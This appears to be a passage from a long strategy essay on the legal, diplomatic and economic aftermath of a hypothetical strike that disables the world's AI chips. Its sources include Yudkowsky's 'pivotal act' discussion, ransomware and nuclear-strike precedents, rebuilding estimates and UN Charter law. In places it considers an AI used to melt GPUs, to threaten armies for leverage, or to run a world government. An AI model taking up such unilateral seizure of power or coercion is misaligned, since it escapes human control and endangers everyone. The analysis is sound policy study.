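Suing such a helper could prove impossible. The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. In 1995 it dismissed Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it could not rule on Australia's dealings with Indonesia without ruling on Indonesia's presence there. If the United States led the coalition, its smaller partners might escape judgment for the same reason.

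States that had agreed in advance to let a coalition disable their AI compute under certain conditions could not complain if the coalition kept to those conditions, because Article 20 treats valid consent as a defence. That consent would not bind countries outside the agreement. If India had never signed, and a strike authorised under the agreement also disabled chips there, India could bring a claim against every state that took part.

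## What a claimant and its host country would face

The host state's police could be at the claimant's offices within hours, though courts might take years to decide whether the state was responsible for the strike. In November 2021, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's published dialogue with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether the team that melted the world's GPUs would have a major government behind it. If not, the reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team, confiscate its AI and make the team use it for other goals.

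Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would be hard to confiscate. If it could find and melt GPUs all over the planet, he wrote, having it melt other things, or show that it could in order to make a credible threat, would probably not be much harder. But he called the scenario unreasonably hypothetical and conceded that he saw no realistic political route to it, even if someone solved the technical problem of making the AI safe. He counts the aftermath as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act, because the team also has to stop everything from falling apart immediately afterwards.

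The threat would protect the team only if the authorities believed the team would carry it out. It would also undermine the team's explanation for the strike, because a developer that said it had acted only to prevent a catastrophe and then threatened its own country's army would look like the danger it had warned about. A commenter on an essay by Critch thought that every government on Earth would regard the team as an enemy and, if able, destroy it at once.

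Critch objects to encouraging anyone to act alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he takes up Yudkowsky's point that an AI able to prevent all others cannot be safe merely because it is weak. This would be equally true of an AI held by a government. Police who confiscated it might be taking over something that only the people they had arrested knew how to control.

### Whether Singapore could protect a developer

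Yudkowsky wrote that it was much easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would safely align the AI. The reader doubted that a small government would be enough, because several major powers would be tempted to seize the AI and the team, and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed so much of other people's property. A reply in the thread said that Singapore would be much less attractive to threaten if it were allied with the team and its AI, "another world power" that could find and melt arbitrary objects.

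How well the AI could protect Singapore depends on what it can do. If it can only disable chips, it offers little protection, because the countries threatening Singapore have already lost their chips. An AI that could also disable warships would be a real deterrent, but it would give Washington and Beijing a much stronger reason to seize it, or to intervene early if they heard about the pact.

They also would not need to invade, because Singapore depends heavily on other countries. Its foreign trade is worth about three times its GDP, it imports more than 90% of its food, and some of its water is piped from Malaysia, which would have just lost its own data centres.

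New Zealand's experience suggests how little pressure may be needed. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. New Zealand police caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. France obstructed some imports from New Zealand, and New Zealand also feared for its butter sales to Europe. In 1986 the two governments accepted a settlement drawn up by the UN secretary-general. France apologised and paid $7 million, and New Zealand released the agents to a French military base in the Pacific. They were supposed to stay there for three years, but France took both home early.

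New Zealand was the victim in that case, had international sympathy and held convicted prisoners, yet it gave them up within a year. Singapore would have none of those advantages. It has defied Washington before, but over much smaller matters, as when it caned an American teenager for vandalism in 1994 despite an appeal from President Clinton. Even then, it reduced the punishment from six strokes to four. The reader's doubts therefore seem justified unless the AI is nearly as powerful as the one in Yudkowsky's example, and a team with such an AI would hardly need Singapore.

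### The demands, from arrest to force

A large host country could resist foreign pressure, but it would have its own reasons to arrest the claimant. Most of the wrecked hardware would be American, so if the claimant were American too, the US government would be prosecuting a crime against its own companies. Deliberately damaging computers carries up to ten years in federal prison, or life if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The public claim would be strong evidence, but prosecutors might offer the engineers a deal because they would urgently need someone to explain how the AI worked and whether it was still running.

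Officials could seize the AI as evidence, but some of them would want to use it. It might be the most capable system left in the world, and the government would have good reason to worry about who else had a copy. American courts can block a seizure, though not always quickly. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a steelworkers' strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. A government could do a great deal with this kind of AI in 55 days. A Chinese developer would have no realistic way to challenge a seizure.

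Other countries would see the host state acquire the weapon that had just destroyed their hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The host state's control of the AI would look like such a monopoly. Beijing would probably care more about the AI than about the people who built it, and would demand that Washington destroy it or put it under international control.

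Syria offers a precedent for giving up a weapon under threat. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, it avoided American air strikes by agreeing to surrender its chemical weapons. Inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014. But in April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. An AI model would be much easier to hide than chemical weapons, because it is a file that anyone with access can copy. Even if the United States destroyed every copy it found, it could still be unable to prove that none was left.

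Foreign prosecutors would also seek the suspects' extradition. Great powers seldom hand over people who acted for them. In 2009 an Italian court tried 23 Americans in their absence, nearly all of them CIA officers, and convicted them of abducting an Egyptian cleric in Milan. None has served a prison sentence in Italy. A developer that had acted against its government's wishes could expect less protection, but the US government would still want to try an American developer's leaders first, and it has no extradition treaty with China. China does not extradite its own citizens.

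Compensation would be the least realistic demand. Replacing the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 would cost about $544 billion at the H100's original price, roughly what Singapore's economy produces in a year. This estimate overstates the cost of the chips, because newer ones provide more computing power for the money, but it leaves out chips installed after 2025, the buildings and the lost business. Iraq paid $52.4 billion for invading Kuwait in 1990, less than a tenth of that estimate, and finished paying in 2022. The developer's shares would be nearly worthless after the strike, and its most valuable asset would be the AI, which its creditors could hardly sell.

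If the host state refused these demands, sanctions would come next. The Security Council could impose them on Singapore but not on the United States or China, which can veto them. Other governments could freeze the developer's foreign assets and ban its products. China could also restrict exports of rare earth metals, as it did in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States, though that would make it harder for everyone to replace the lost chips. Governments might seriously consider using force against a small host state, but using it against a nuclear power would be very dangerous.

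### Libya after Lockerbie and Afghanistan in 2001

Libya and the Taliban both refused to hand over suspects after attacks on Americans. Libya faced years of sanctions after a bomb destroyed an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, while the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda, faced an invasion.

| | Libya | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Pan Am Flight 103, December 1988, 270 dead | 11 September 2001, nearly 3,000 dead |
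| Demands | Surrender two suspects, accept responsibility, disclose all evidence, pay compensation | Hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close its camps, let Americans inspect them |
| Date of the demands | 27 November 1991 | 20 September 2001 |
| Reply | Libya refused to extradite the men and offered to try them itself | The Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden without evidence |
| Next step | UN sanctions, voted after four months | American bombing after 17 days |
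| Outcome | Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 and agreed in 2003 to pay $2.7 billion | The Taliban lost power by December 2001, but bin Laden escaped |

The number of deaths explains part of the difference, and so does timing. American and Scottish prosecutors took almost three years to charge the two Libyans, and by then the public had less appetite for immediate revenge. In 2001 Americans thought another attack might come at any moment from an organisation that still had its camps and its leaders. The Taliban had also been refusing to surrender bin Laden since before the attack. The Security Council had demanded that they hand him over in 1999, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa.

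On 14 October 2001, a week into the US bombing of Afghanistan, a senior Taliban official offered to send bin Laden to a third country if the United States stopped bombing and produced evidence of his guilt. President Bush rejected the offer. A similar compromise had worked with Libya over the two men accused of the Lockerbie bombing. Britain and the United States spent years rejecting a trial on neutral ground before proposing one in 1998, to be held in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Libya handed over both men the following April, and the judges convicted one and acquitted the other. The arrangement let Libya give way without sending its citizens to either accusing country.

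After a strike on AI compute, the host state's position would depend heavily on whether the AI could strike again. If the host state had switched it off and foreign experts could confirm this, other governments could take the time to negotiate over suspects and money, as they did with Libya. If the AI was still running in the hands of people the state would not arrest, other governments would be under the same pressure to act quickly as Washington was in 2001. A neutral court in the Netherlands could try the suspects, but that would not remove the threat from the AI, and moving the AI there would give the Dutch government a weapon that no other country wanted it to have.

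Libya and the Taliban could both ask for evidence because neither the bombers nor, at first, bin Laden had admitted anything. If a developer publicly claimed the strike, its host state would lose that excuse and would have to say openly whether it would protect people who had admitted the act.

### The data-centre attacks of 2026

Data centres became common targets in war in 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British group that studies the environmental effects of conflict, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October.

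The first large attacks came in March, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon told customers that the attacks had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that the fire-suppression systems had caused water damage. In September it said it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. By then, the Emirates were reportedly reviewing plans for Stargate UAE, a vast AI campus that Iran had threatened by name.

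The exchange between Russia and Ukraine is better documented, because both sides announced what they were doing. On 27 September Russia's Defence Ministry said its drones had hit data centres belonging to two companies in Kyiv, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry joked it had put Ukrainian soldiers on a "digital detox". On 6 October the ministry named four more data centres and said it wanted to disrupt Ukraine's military communications and logistics, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026).

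Ukraine responded two days later with a drone attack on a data centre in the Ryazan region belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. President Zelensky said that Ukraine was answering in kind, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). On 9 October the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point said its drones had disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data centre, in the Kaluga region, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

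The best evidence of damage is for a third site, because the victim itself reported it. According to AsiaOne's *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026), Yandex said on 11 October that a drone attack had shut down its data centre in Vladimir, and users had outages across the company's services. Martin reports that the three attacks made it harder for Russians to send emails, make payments and find their way around. Yandex's three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine hit, and they ran on American Nvidia chips that Russia will struggle to replace.

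After the attacks, many social media users claimed that Russian propaganda accounts had suddenly gone quiet, and Zelensky suggested something similar. *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* (Fornusek, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence of this. Many people would probably also credit a global strike with effects it didn't have, and a claimant might willingly let them believe it.

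Ukraine's retaliation did not stop Russia from striking data centres. On the day Yandex reported the Vladimir attack, Russia's Defence Ministry announced new strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). On 16 October the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Putin that Russian forces were hitting data centres according to plan. Putin replied that mass strikes on Ukraine's military industry and logistics must continue. The state news agency's tally, in Sputnik's *俄军10月打击5个乌克兰数据中心* (2026), lists five Ukrainian data centres hit in October but omits the four that the ministry had named on 6 October, so it is hard to get a total even from Russia's own claims.

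### What these attacks reveal about a strike in peacetime

These attacks show that governments will treat a private company's data centre as a military target, and that a victim able to respond may choose a similar target. Ukraine had other options, but Zelensky chose a response he could present as a fair return. Retaliating in kind would be difficult after a global strike, because the attacker might have no working data centres left to hit.

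They reveal much less about how a country at peace would react. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so Zelensky only had to decide what to hit next. He did not have to decide whether to start a war, open an investigation or demand that anyone hand over suspects. A peacetime president whose country lost its AI compute would have to make all of those decisions, probably for the first time.

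Fire Point's announcement is a poor comparison for an AI developer claiming a strike it carried out alone. Fire Point makes weapons for an army at war, and its claim did not raise the question of whether Ukraine would disown it. With the AI developer, the question of whether its host country would disown it would arise immediately.

Attacks in countries at peace have been less open. CEOBS describes an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 18 October, probably aimed at Starlink equipment. There were claims that Russia had commissioned it. If so, Russia, which boasts about attacking data centres in a country it is fighting, used intermediaries in a NATO member, where an open attack could bring the whole alliance into a war.

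### Whether a claim limits retaliation or forces it

The main argument that a claim limits retaliation is that it would clear innocent suspects. If a developer convincingly admits a strike, Washington has less reason to bomb China, and Beijing has less reason to blame Washington. The claim also gives governments an alternative to war, because they can arrest people, hold a trial and freeze bank accounts in view of an angry public.

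A public claim makes it much harder for a leader to do nothing. Syria could ignore the bombing of its reactor partly because Israel kept quiet, and Iran's denial made it easier for Saudi Arabia not to hit back after Abqaiq. Governments could not keep up that kind of pretence if a chief executive appeared on television to explain why the world's AI had to be destroyed. Some would feel they had to respond just to discourage imitators.

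Open attacks by states have still sometimes ended quickly. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq and immediately said so. More than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries but none died, and President Trump decided not to strike back. On 16 January 2024 Iran bombed what it called a militant base in Pakistan. Two days later Pakistan bombed what it called militant hideouts in Iran, and by the end of the month both ambassadors had returned. Pakistan's leaders probably could not have ignored an attack that Iran had announced, but because everyone knew who was responsible for each strike, they could match it and stop. The Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres were just as open and did not stop, which suggests that openness helps only when both sides want the fighting to end.

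A claim by a company would therefore probably force some response but make war less likely, provided the host state acted against the company. The United States would have strong reasons of its own to do so. The greater danger would come a few days later, if Beijing saw the arrests but could not find out what had happened to the AI. Offering to let Chinese experts watch American officials shut the AI down might do more to prevent retaliation than handing over the chief executive, but the offer would be much harder to get through Congress.

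A claim by a coalition of states would be more dangerous. No police force could arrest the governments responsible, so a country that wanted to punish them would have to use sanctions or force. If the coalition included the United States, most victims would settle for protests and sanctions. China might not, especially if it believed the coalition still had its own AI.

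## Preventing the destroyed compute from being rebuilt

The owners of the destroyed machines would order replacements while governments were still arguing about punishment. People discussing Yudkowsky's example have objected that the strike would not be a pivotal act unless something stopped factories from filling those orders. One suggestion was to leave behind microscopic machines that would keep destroying GPUs, but engineers would probably design chips the machines would not recognise. Without a way to keep destroying new chips, the attacker would have to persuade or frighten people into doing without AI compute.

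### How long replacement would take

The simplest estimate divides what the strike destroyed by what factories make in a year:

restoration time = destroyed stock ÷ yearly production

If the stock of AI compute had been doubling every year, chipmakers were about to add as much in the next year as already existed. Replacing everything would then take about a year, provided the factories survived and output kept growing as planned.

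Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which chipmakers sold about 4 million in the last quarter. Quarterly output has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, chipmakers would sell about 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million in the next three quarters, or 19 million in all. If a strike had destroyed every AI chip at the end of 2025, they would have replaced the lost compute in a little over nine months.

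The result is much the same for a strike at any other date, as long as growth is steady. Suppose the stock S grows by a factor of g each year. T years after the strike, chipmakers have produced S(gᵀ − 1) of new compute, which equals S when gᵀ = 2. The restoration time is therefore the doubling time, ln 2 ÷ ln g years. If output stays at its level on the day of the strike, restoration takes 1 ÷ ln g years.

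| Growth per year | Output keeps growing | Output stays level |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 17 months |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 13 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 11 months |

Factories would find it hard to beat these times because they have little capacity to divert from other products. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. Money could also run short. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and took most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion. A strike would cut those profits, because Google and Meta use AI chips to choose the advertisements they show. Recovery would take even longer if the strike had wrecked buildings as well as chips. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they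 are not statistically significant.

A single dangerous project could recover before the whole stock of compute did. In December 2025, OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than six weeks of production at that time. If a government gave one developer first claim on every new chip, the developer could be back at its old level within months. Installing the chips would add some time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to do this in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

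The effect of one strike also fades, because it removes a fixed quantity of compute from a growing total. If growth of 2.5-fold a year resumed at once, the world would have 14.6 times its old stock after three years instead of 15.6 times. That 6% gap equals less than a month of growth. Research would probably lose more time, since many experiments would have stopped for months, but the strike would still only delay the danger.

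### Deterrence and compellence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from coercing an opponent into giving it up. By that distinction, a strike destroys chips by force, but keeping their owners from replacing them is coercion.

Schelling also distinguished two kinds of coercion. Deterrence is meant to keep an opponent from starting something, so the deterring side can announce a line and wait, for decades if necessary. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is meant to make an opponent do something or stop doing it, so the compelling side has to keep applying pressure until the opponent gives way. Compellence is usually harder because a government that yields to it has to change course publicly, while a government that is deterred can say it never meant to act.

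A ban on rebuilding would be deterrence for a country with no AI industry, since the country would only have to refrain from starting one. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, would have to halt production lines that were already running, and its customers would have to cancel their orders, which makes the ban compellence for them. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, regards the distinction as a matter of definition, since making someone stop is the same as deterring them from continuing. The logic is sound, but people tend to resist more when they have to back down publicly.

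To compel anyone, an attacker needs a clear demand, a deadline, a credible threat to repeat the harm, and some assurance that the harm will end if the target complies.

A demand not to rebuild would be hard to word. The same chips are used to select advertisements, run chatbots and train new models, so a ban would need a limit, such as a maximum number of chips at one site. Somebody would also have to answer questions about borderline cases. Schelling thought a deadline was essential, because without one an opponent can keep promising to comply soon, but he also thought that setting it too early makes compliance impossible. Here the deadline could not be much more than a few months away, or the new chips would already be running.

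Owners need assurance that they won't be struck again if they don't rebuild, because otherwise they have no reason to hold back. They also need to know that their rivals will be held to the same rule. Washington might accept a ban that also bound Beijing, but not one that let Beijing go ahead alone. An attacker that claimed the strike and could hit anyone could in theory promise each government that the others would be stopped too. If both governments would prefer a halt to a race but don't trust each other, that promise could make a halt possible.

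An attacker that stays silent gives up the demand, the deadline and the assurance. It keeps part of the threat, because the damage proves that somebody was able to carry out such a strike once. But owners would not know what provoked the strike. They might think the attacker objected to very large models, to American chips or to one particular customer. Most of these theories would lead them to spend more on security rather than buy fewer chips.

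### The argument for claiming the strike

It seems to follow that an attacker who wants to prevent rebuilding must claim the strike. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, contend that "coercion in cyberspace requires attribution to be effective". Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that anonymity protects attackers from retaliation but makes it hard to extract concessions, since the victim does not know whom to concede to. He also thought that cyber attacks mostly do temporary damage, which changes the balance of power only if someone follows it with physical force. A strike whose effects wore off in nine months would fit that description.

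Blagden disagrees, arguing that a coercer has to reveal what it wants, because nobody can comply with a secret demand, but not who it is. On this view, an anonymous message telling the world not to rebuild could be enough.

However, Blagden mainly shows how victims can fight back against anonymous coercion. They can infer what the attacker values from its demand, and threaten that without knowing who the attacker is. If an unidentified NATO member attacked Russia, Russia could threaten interests that all NATO members share. An attacker who demanded a halt to AI would reveal that it feared AI. Governments could then warn that they would answer another strike by spending more on AI and dropping their safety rules, which would hurt the attacker's cause. They might also retaliate against researchers and campaigners who wanted AI to slow down but had nothing to do with the strike. Blagden accepts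 that such retaliation can harm innocent people.

Another of his suggestions could briefly help a silent attacker. He thinks a state under false suspicion can clear itself by refusing to benefit from the attack. If Washington thought Beijing had carried out the strike to overtake it, Beijing could leave its own data centres empty for a time as evidence of innocence. I doubt many governments would do this for long, because it would be expensive and hard to verify, and each would worry that its rivals were using the time to get ahead.

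### Ransomware, private threats and unexplained failures

Criminals regularly coerce people without giving their real names. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computers and demand payment for the key. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide did this to Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days and paid roughly $4.4 million, and the gang sent the key. Colonial could expect this because DarkSide had a reputation to protect, and victims would stop paying a gang known to cheat.

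A pseudonym does little to guarantee a promise, though. In 2024, Change Healthcare, an American medical payments processor, paid $22 million to a gang that then disappeared, and a second group soon demanded money for the same data.

A ransom is also much easier to demand than a ban on AI compute. The victim pays once and gets back something it needs. Attackers who destroyed compute would have nothing to give back and would be asking for decades of restraint. The "Guardians of Peace" could not get even two weeks of compliance from Sony, which cancelled the cinema release of *The Interview* on 17 December 2014 and released the film online a week later.

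A private threat might work better than a public one, since it spares leaders pressure at home. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. They were gone by the following April, and both governments kept the deal secret for years. After a strike, a president who had received a private ultimatum could present a halt in chip purchases as a new safety policy.

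The attacker would not need to reach every government, since so few companies make advanced chips. But it would have to reach Beijing, because Huawei has its own manufacturing chain, which produced about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The halt itself could not be secret, because TSMC and Nvidia publish their sales, and their shareholders would want a better explanation than concern about safety. More fundamentally, an attacker that privately identifies itself to a government has told that government whom to arrest. If it stays anonymous even in private, it will struggle, as ransomware gangs do, to assure governments that it will keep its promises.

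Fear might discourage investment without any message at all. Suppose an owner can rebuild a data centre at cost K and expects it to earn R if nobody destroys it. If p is the probability that another strike destroys it before it has earned anything, rebuilding pays when (1 − p)R is greater than K, or

p < 1 − K ÷ R

An owner who expects to earn one and a half times the cost would give up once p rose above a third. A government that feared a rival would otherwise reach superintelligence first might value the same data centre at ten times its cost, and it would then keep building until p reached 90%. Repeated mysterious failures would therefore probably drive away commercial investors long before they stopped a great power.

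Investors in the Gulf have had to consider the risk of another attack since Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in March 2026. Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that insurance there has become more expensive, and that cloud companies cannot reasonably promise their customers that it won't happen again. Amazon has still committed to replacing the damaged equipment. Investors in the Gulf know who the attacker is and can watch for a peace agreement. After an unexplained strike, investors would have no such sign that the danger had passed, and some might stay away for longer.

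Governments can be much more stubborn. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service at its Natanz plant, probably because of Stuxnet. Nobody had threatened it with more breakdowns if it kept enriching uranium, and it did not yet know that sabotage was the cause. It replaced the machines within months, and by 2013 it had installed about twice as many centrifuges as before the damage.

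### What happened after strikes on nuclear programmes

The closest evidence on rebuilding comes from attacks on nuclear facilities, which, like AI compute, are expensive, politically important and built with scarce equipment. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 such attacks between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less successful, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

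The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two: Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor and its 2007 attack on Syria's al-Kibar reactor.

Israel announced the Osirak raid the day after carrying it out. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid set off a new, secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had meant the reactor to give its scientists experience, not to produce plutonium for a bomb. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Saddam Hussein increased both the number of scientists and the funding at Iraq's main nuclear centre tenfold. The new programme was very inefficient, but when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a weapon.

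The raid did make Iraq's task harder. Braut-Hegghammer found that it forced the Iraqis onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and Fuhrmann and Kreps note that France, a critical supplier until then, refused to help afterwards. Iraq then had fewer means of building a bomb but a much stronger wish to have one. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for a military success that leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

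Syria never rebuilt its reactor, although Israel's silence meant that it faced no open demand not to. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests why the two countries might have behaved differently. A state with little nuclear industry may decide that starting again is too expensive, and may struggle to find suppliers. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner, and has scientists and officials who want to carry on. For states in between, she expects mixed results. If the same is true of AI, a strike might persuade some smaller countries to give up on their own AI compute, but the United States and China would be among the last to stop.

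In Iran, the most recent case, the attackers did almost everything the theory of compellence recommends. The United States and Israel openly bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, said what they wanted, and attacked again in 2026. On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026).

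Satellite images are less reassuring. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* describes a CNN report that found no restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, but found repair work at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* reports that Iran is rapidly rebuilding a facility at Parchin, which Israel has attacked at least twice since 2024, with heavier blast protection than before. Grossi may have been speaking only about the facilities his agency normally inspects, which would reconcile his account with the images.

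Since the June 2025 bombing, the IAEA has also been unable to verify the status of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms. In November 2026 the agency said it did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site at Isfahan or whether the site held any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

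Open, repeated force may well be keeping Iran from rebuilding its best-known sites. It is hard to be sure, because Iran has also been fighting a war and we do not know what it would have rebuilt in peacetime. What remains of the programme is harder to monitor. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that strikes could drive nuclear work underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

Large AI data centres are harder to hide than centrifuges. A chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. A state could spread its chips over many smaller sites, but that would make it harder to train a large model. The scale of smuggling into China suggests that the chips themselves are easy to move unnoticed.

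Companies that depend on customers and investors could not rebuild much compute in secret, but armies and intelligence agencies could. A strike meant to stop dangerous AI might therefore move AI development from companies that publish at least some of their safety tests to state programmes that publish nothing.

### How long the threat would last

A threat to repeat the strike has to stay believable for as long as people want AI chips, and cyber weapons are poorly suited to this. Blagden points out that outsiders often cannot judge what such a weapon can do until someone uses it, and that using it exposes the weakness it relied on, which defenders can then fix. After a strike, every chipmaker would check its next design against whatever investigators had found. The attacker might then be unable to strike again, and its threat to do so would be a bluff.

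Suppose owners initially put the chance that a rebuilt data centre would be destroyed at 90%, and their estimate halves every six months as defences improve. The commercial owner in the earlier example, who won't rebuild if the risk is above a third, would start after about nine months. The government that tolerates a risk of up to 90% would start almost immediately. Both might order chips even sooner, expecting the threat to have faded by the time the chips arrived.

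Rivals might also acquire the same ability, since open-weight models have tended to match the leading models within months. They could use it to protect their own hardware or to threaten whatever the claimant had left. Losing most of their training chips would slow them down, but the strike would not erase the models they had already trained, and a few surviving servers might be enough to run one.

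A developer could try to stay ahead by sparing its own compute and continuing to improve its AI. But it would then be forbidding everyone else to own what it had kept, and no government would believe that compliance would end the danger. If it destroyed its own chips too, governments would find its assurance more convincing, but it might have no way left to enforce the ban. Some critics of pivotal acts conclude that the team responsible would have to become a kind of world government run with AI. That seems right if the developer's threat is the only thing enforcing the ban.

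A coalition of states would be better placed because it would not depend on one secret method. Inspections, export controls and bombs still work when everyone knows about them. Martin reports that days after Ukraine attacked Yandex's data centres, it hit a data centre that the Russian bank Sberbank was still building. States can also lift sanctions or sign treaties, so their assurances are worth more than a company's.

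Such a coalition might not need a strike to prevent rebuilding. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only one Dutch company makes. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands all agreed, they could halt most production by law. China would still make some chips, and the coalition would have to decide whether to bargain with Beijing over them or threaten to destroy them.

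## Whether an openly declared preventive strike is accepted as legitimate

A coalition that threatened to destroy other countries' AI chips would need many governments to accept that it had the right to do so. A developer that claimed responsibility for a strike would need this acceptance even more, since it would have no army to protect it. Acceptance depends partly on the law and partly on whether people think the strike was justified, and people sometimes approve of an illegal act.

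### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter makes two exceptions. Article 42 allows the Security Council to take military action to maintain or restore peace if it judges sanctions and other peaceful measures inadequate. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack.

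Many lawyers also accept a right to act just before an attack. They usually trace it to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and set fire to the boat. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

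Lawyers call an attack that meets this test pre-emptive, because the enemy is about to strike. A preventive attack is aimed at a danger that may arise later. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, as summarised by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions on when states may use force. The most permissive would allow force against a future threat, especially one to a state's existence. The second allows it only against an imminent attack, and the strictest only once an attack has occurred. Milanovic reports that most international lawyers consider the first position "legally untenable".

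Much then depends on what "imminent" means. The majority view in the Tallinn Manual is that a state may act in its last feasible window of opportunity, even if the attack is some way off. The adversary must still be committed to attacking, which limits how far this reading applies to AI, even if there would be no chance to stop a superintelligence once it exists, as people who fear it expect. A company training a model that it hopes to sell has no plan to attack, and if the model escaped its control, that would be an accident, not an armed attack by the company. The legal case would be much stronger against a state that was building AI as a weapon and had said whom it meant to use it on.

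### Kosovo and the "illegal but legitimate" verdict

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces' violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorised the campaign, and Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution that did. Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Council to demand that it stop, and the Council refused by 12 votes to three.

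The following year an independent commission of scholars and former officials concluded that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it. The commission considered it legitimate because governments had exhausted diplomacy and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

This verdict would not help a defendant in court, but it explains how governments can break the law and keep the support of others. NATO had the advantage that all 19 members had agreed to act, after months of warnings and failed peace talks, and that the UN Security Council had already called the situation in Kosovo a threat to peace in the region. Television also made the harm visible by showing refugees leaving their villages. Someone who destroyed the world's AI compute would be trying to prevent a harm that had not begun and that many people do not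 expect.

### Three declared attacks on nuclear programmes

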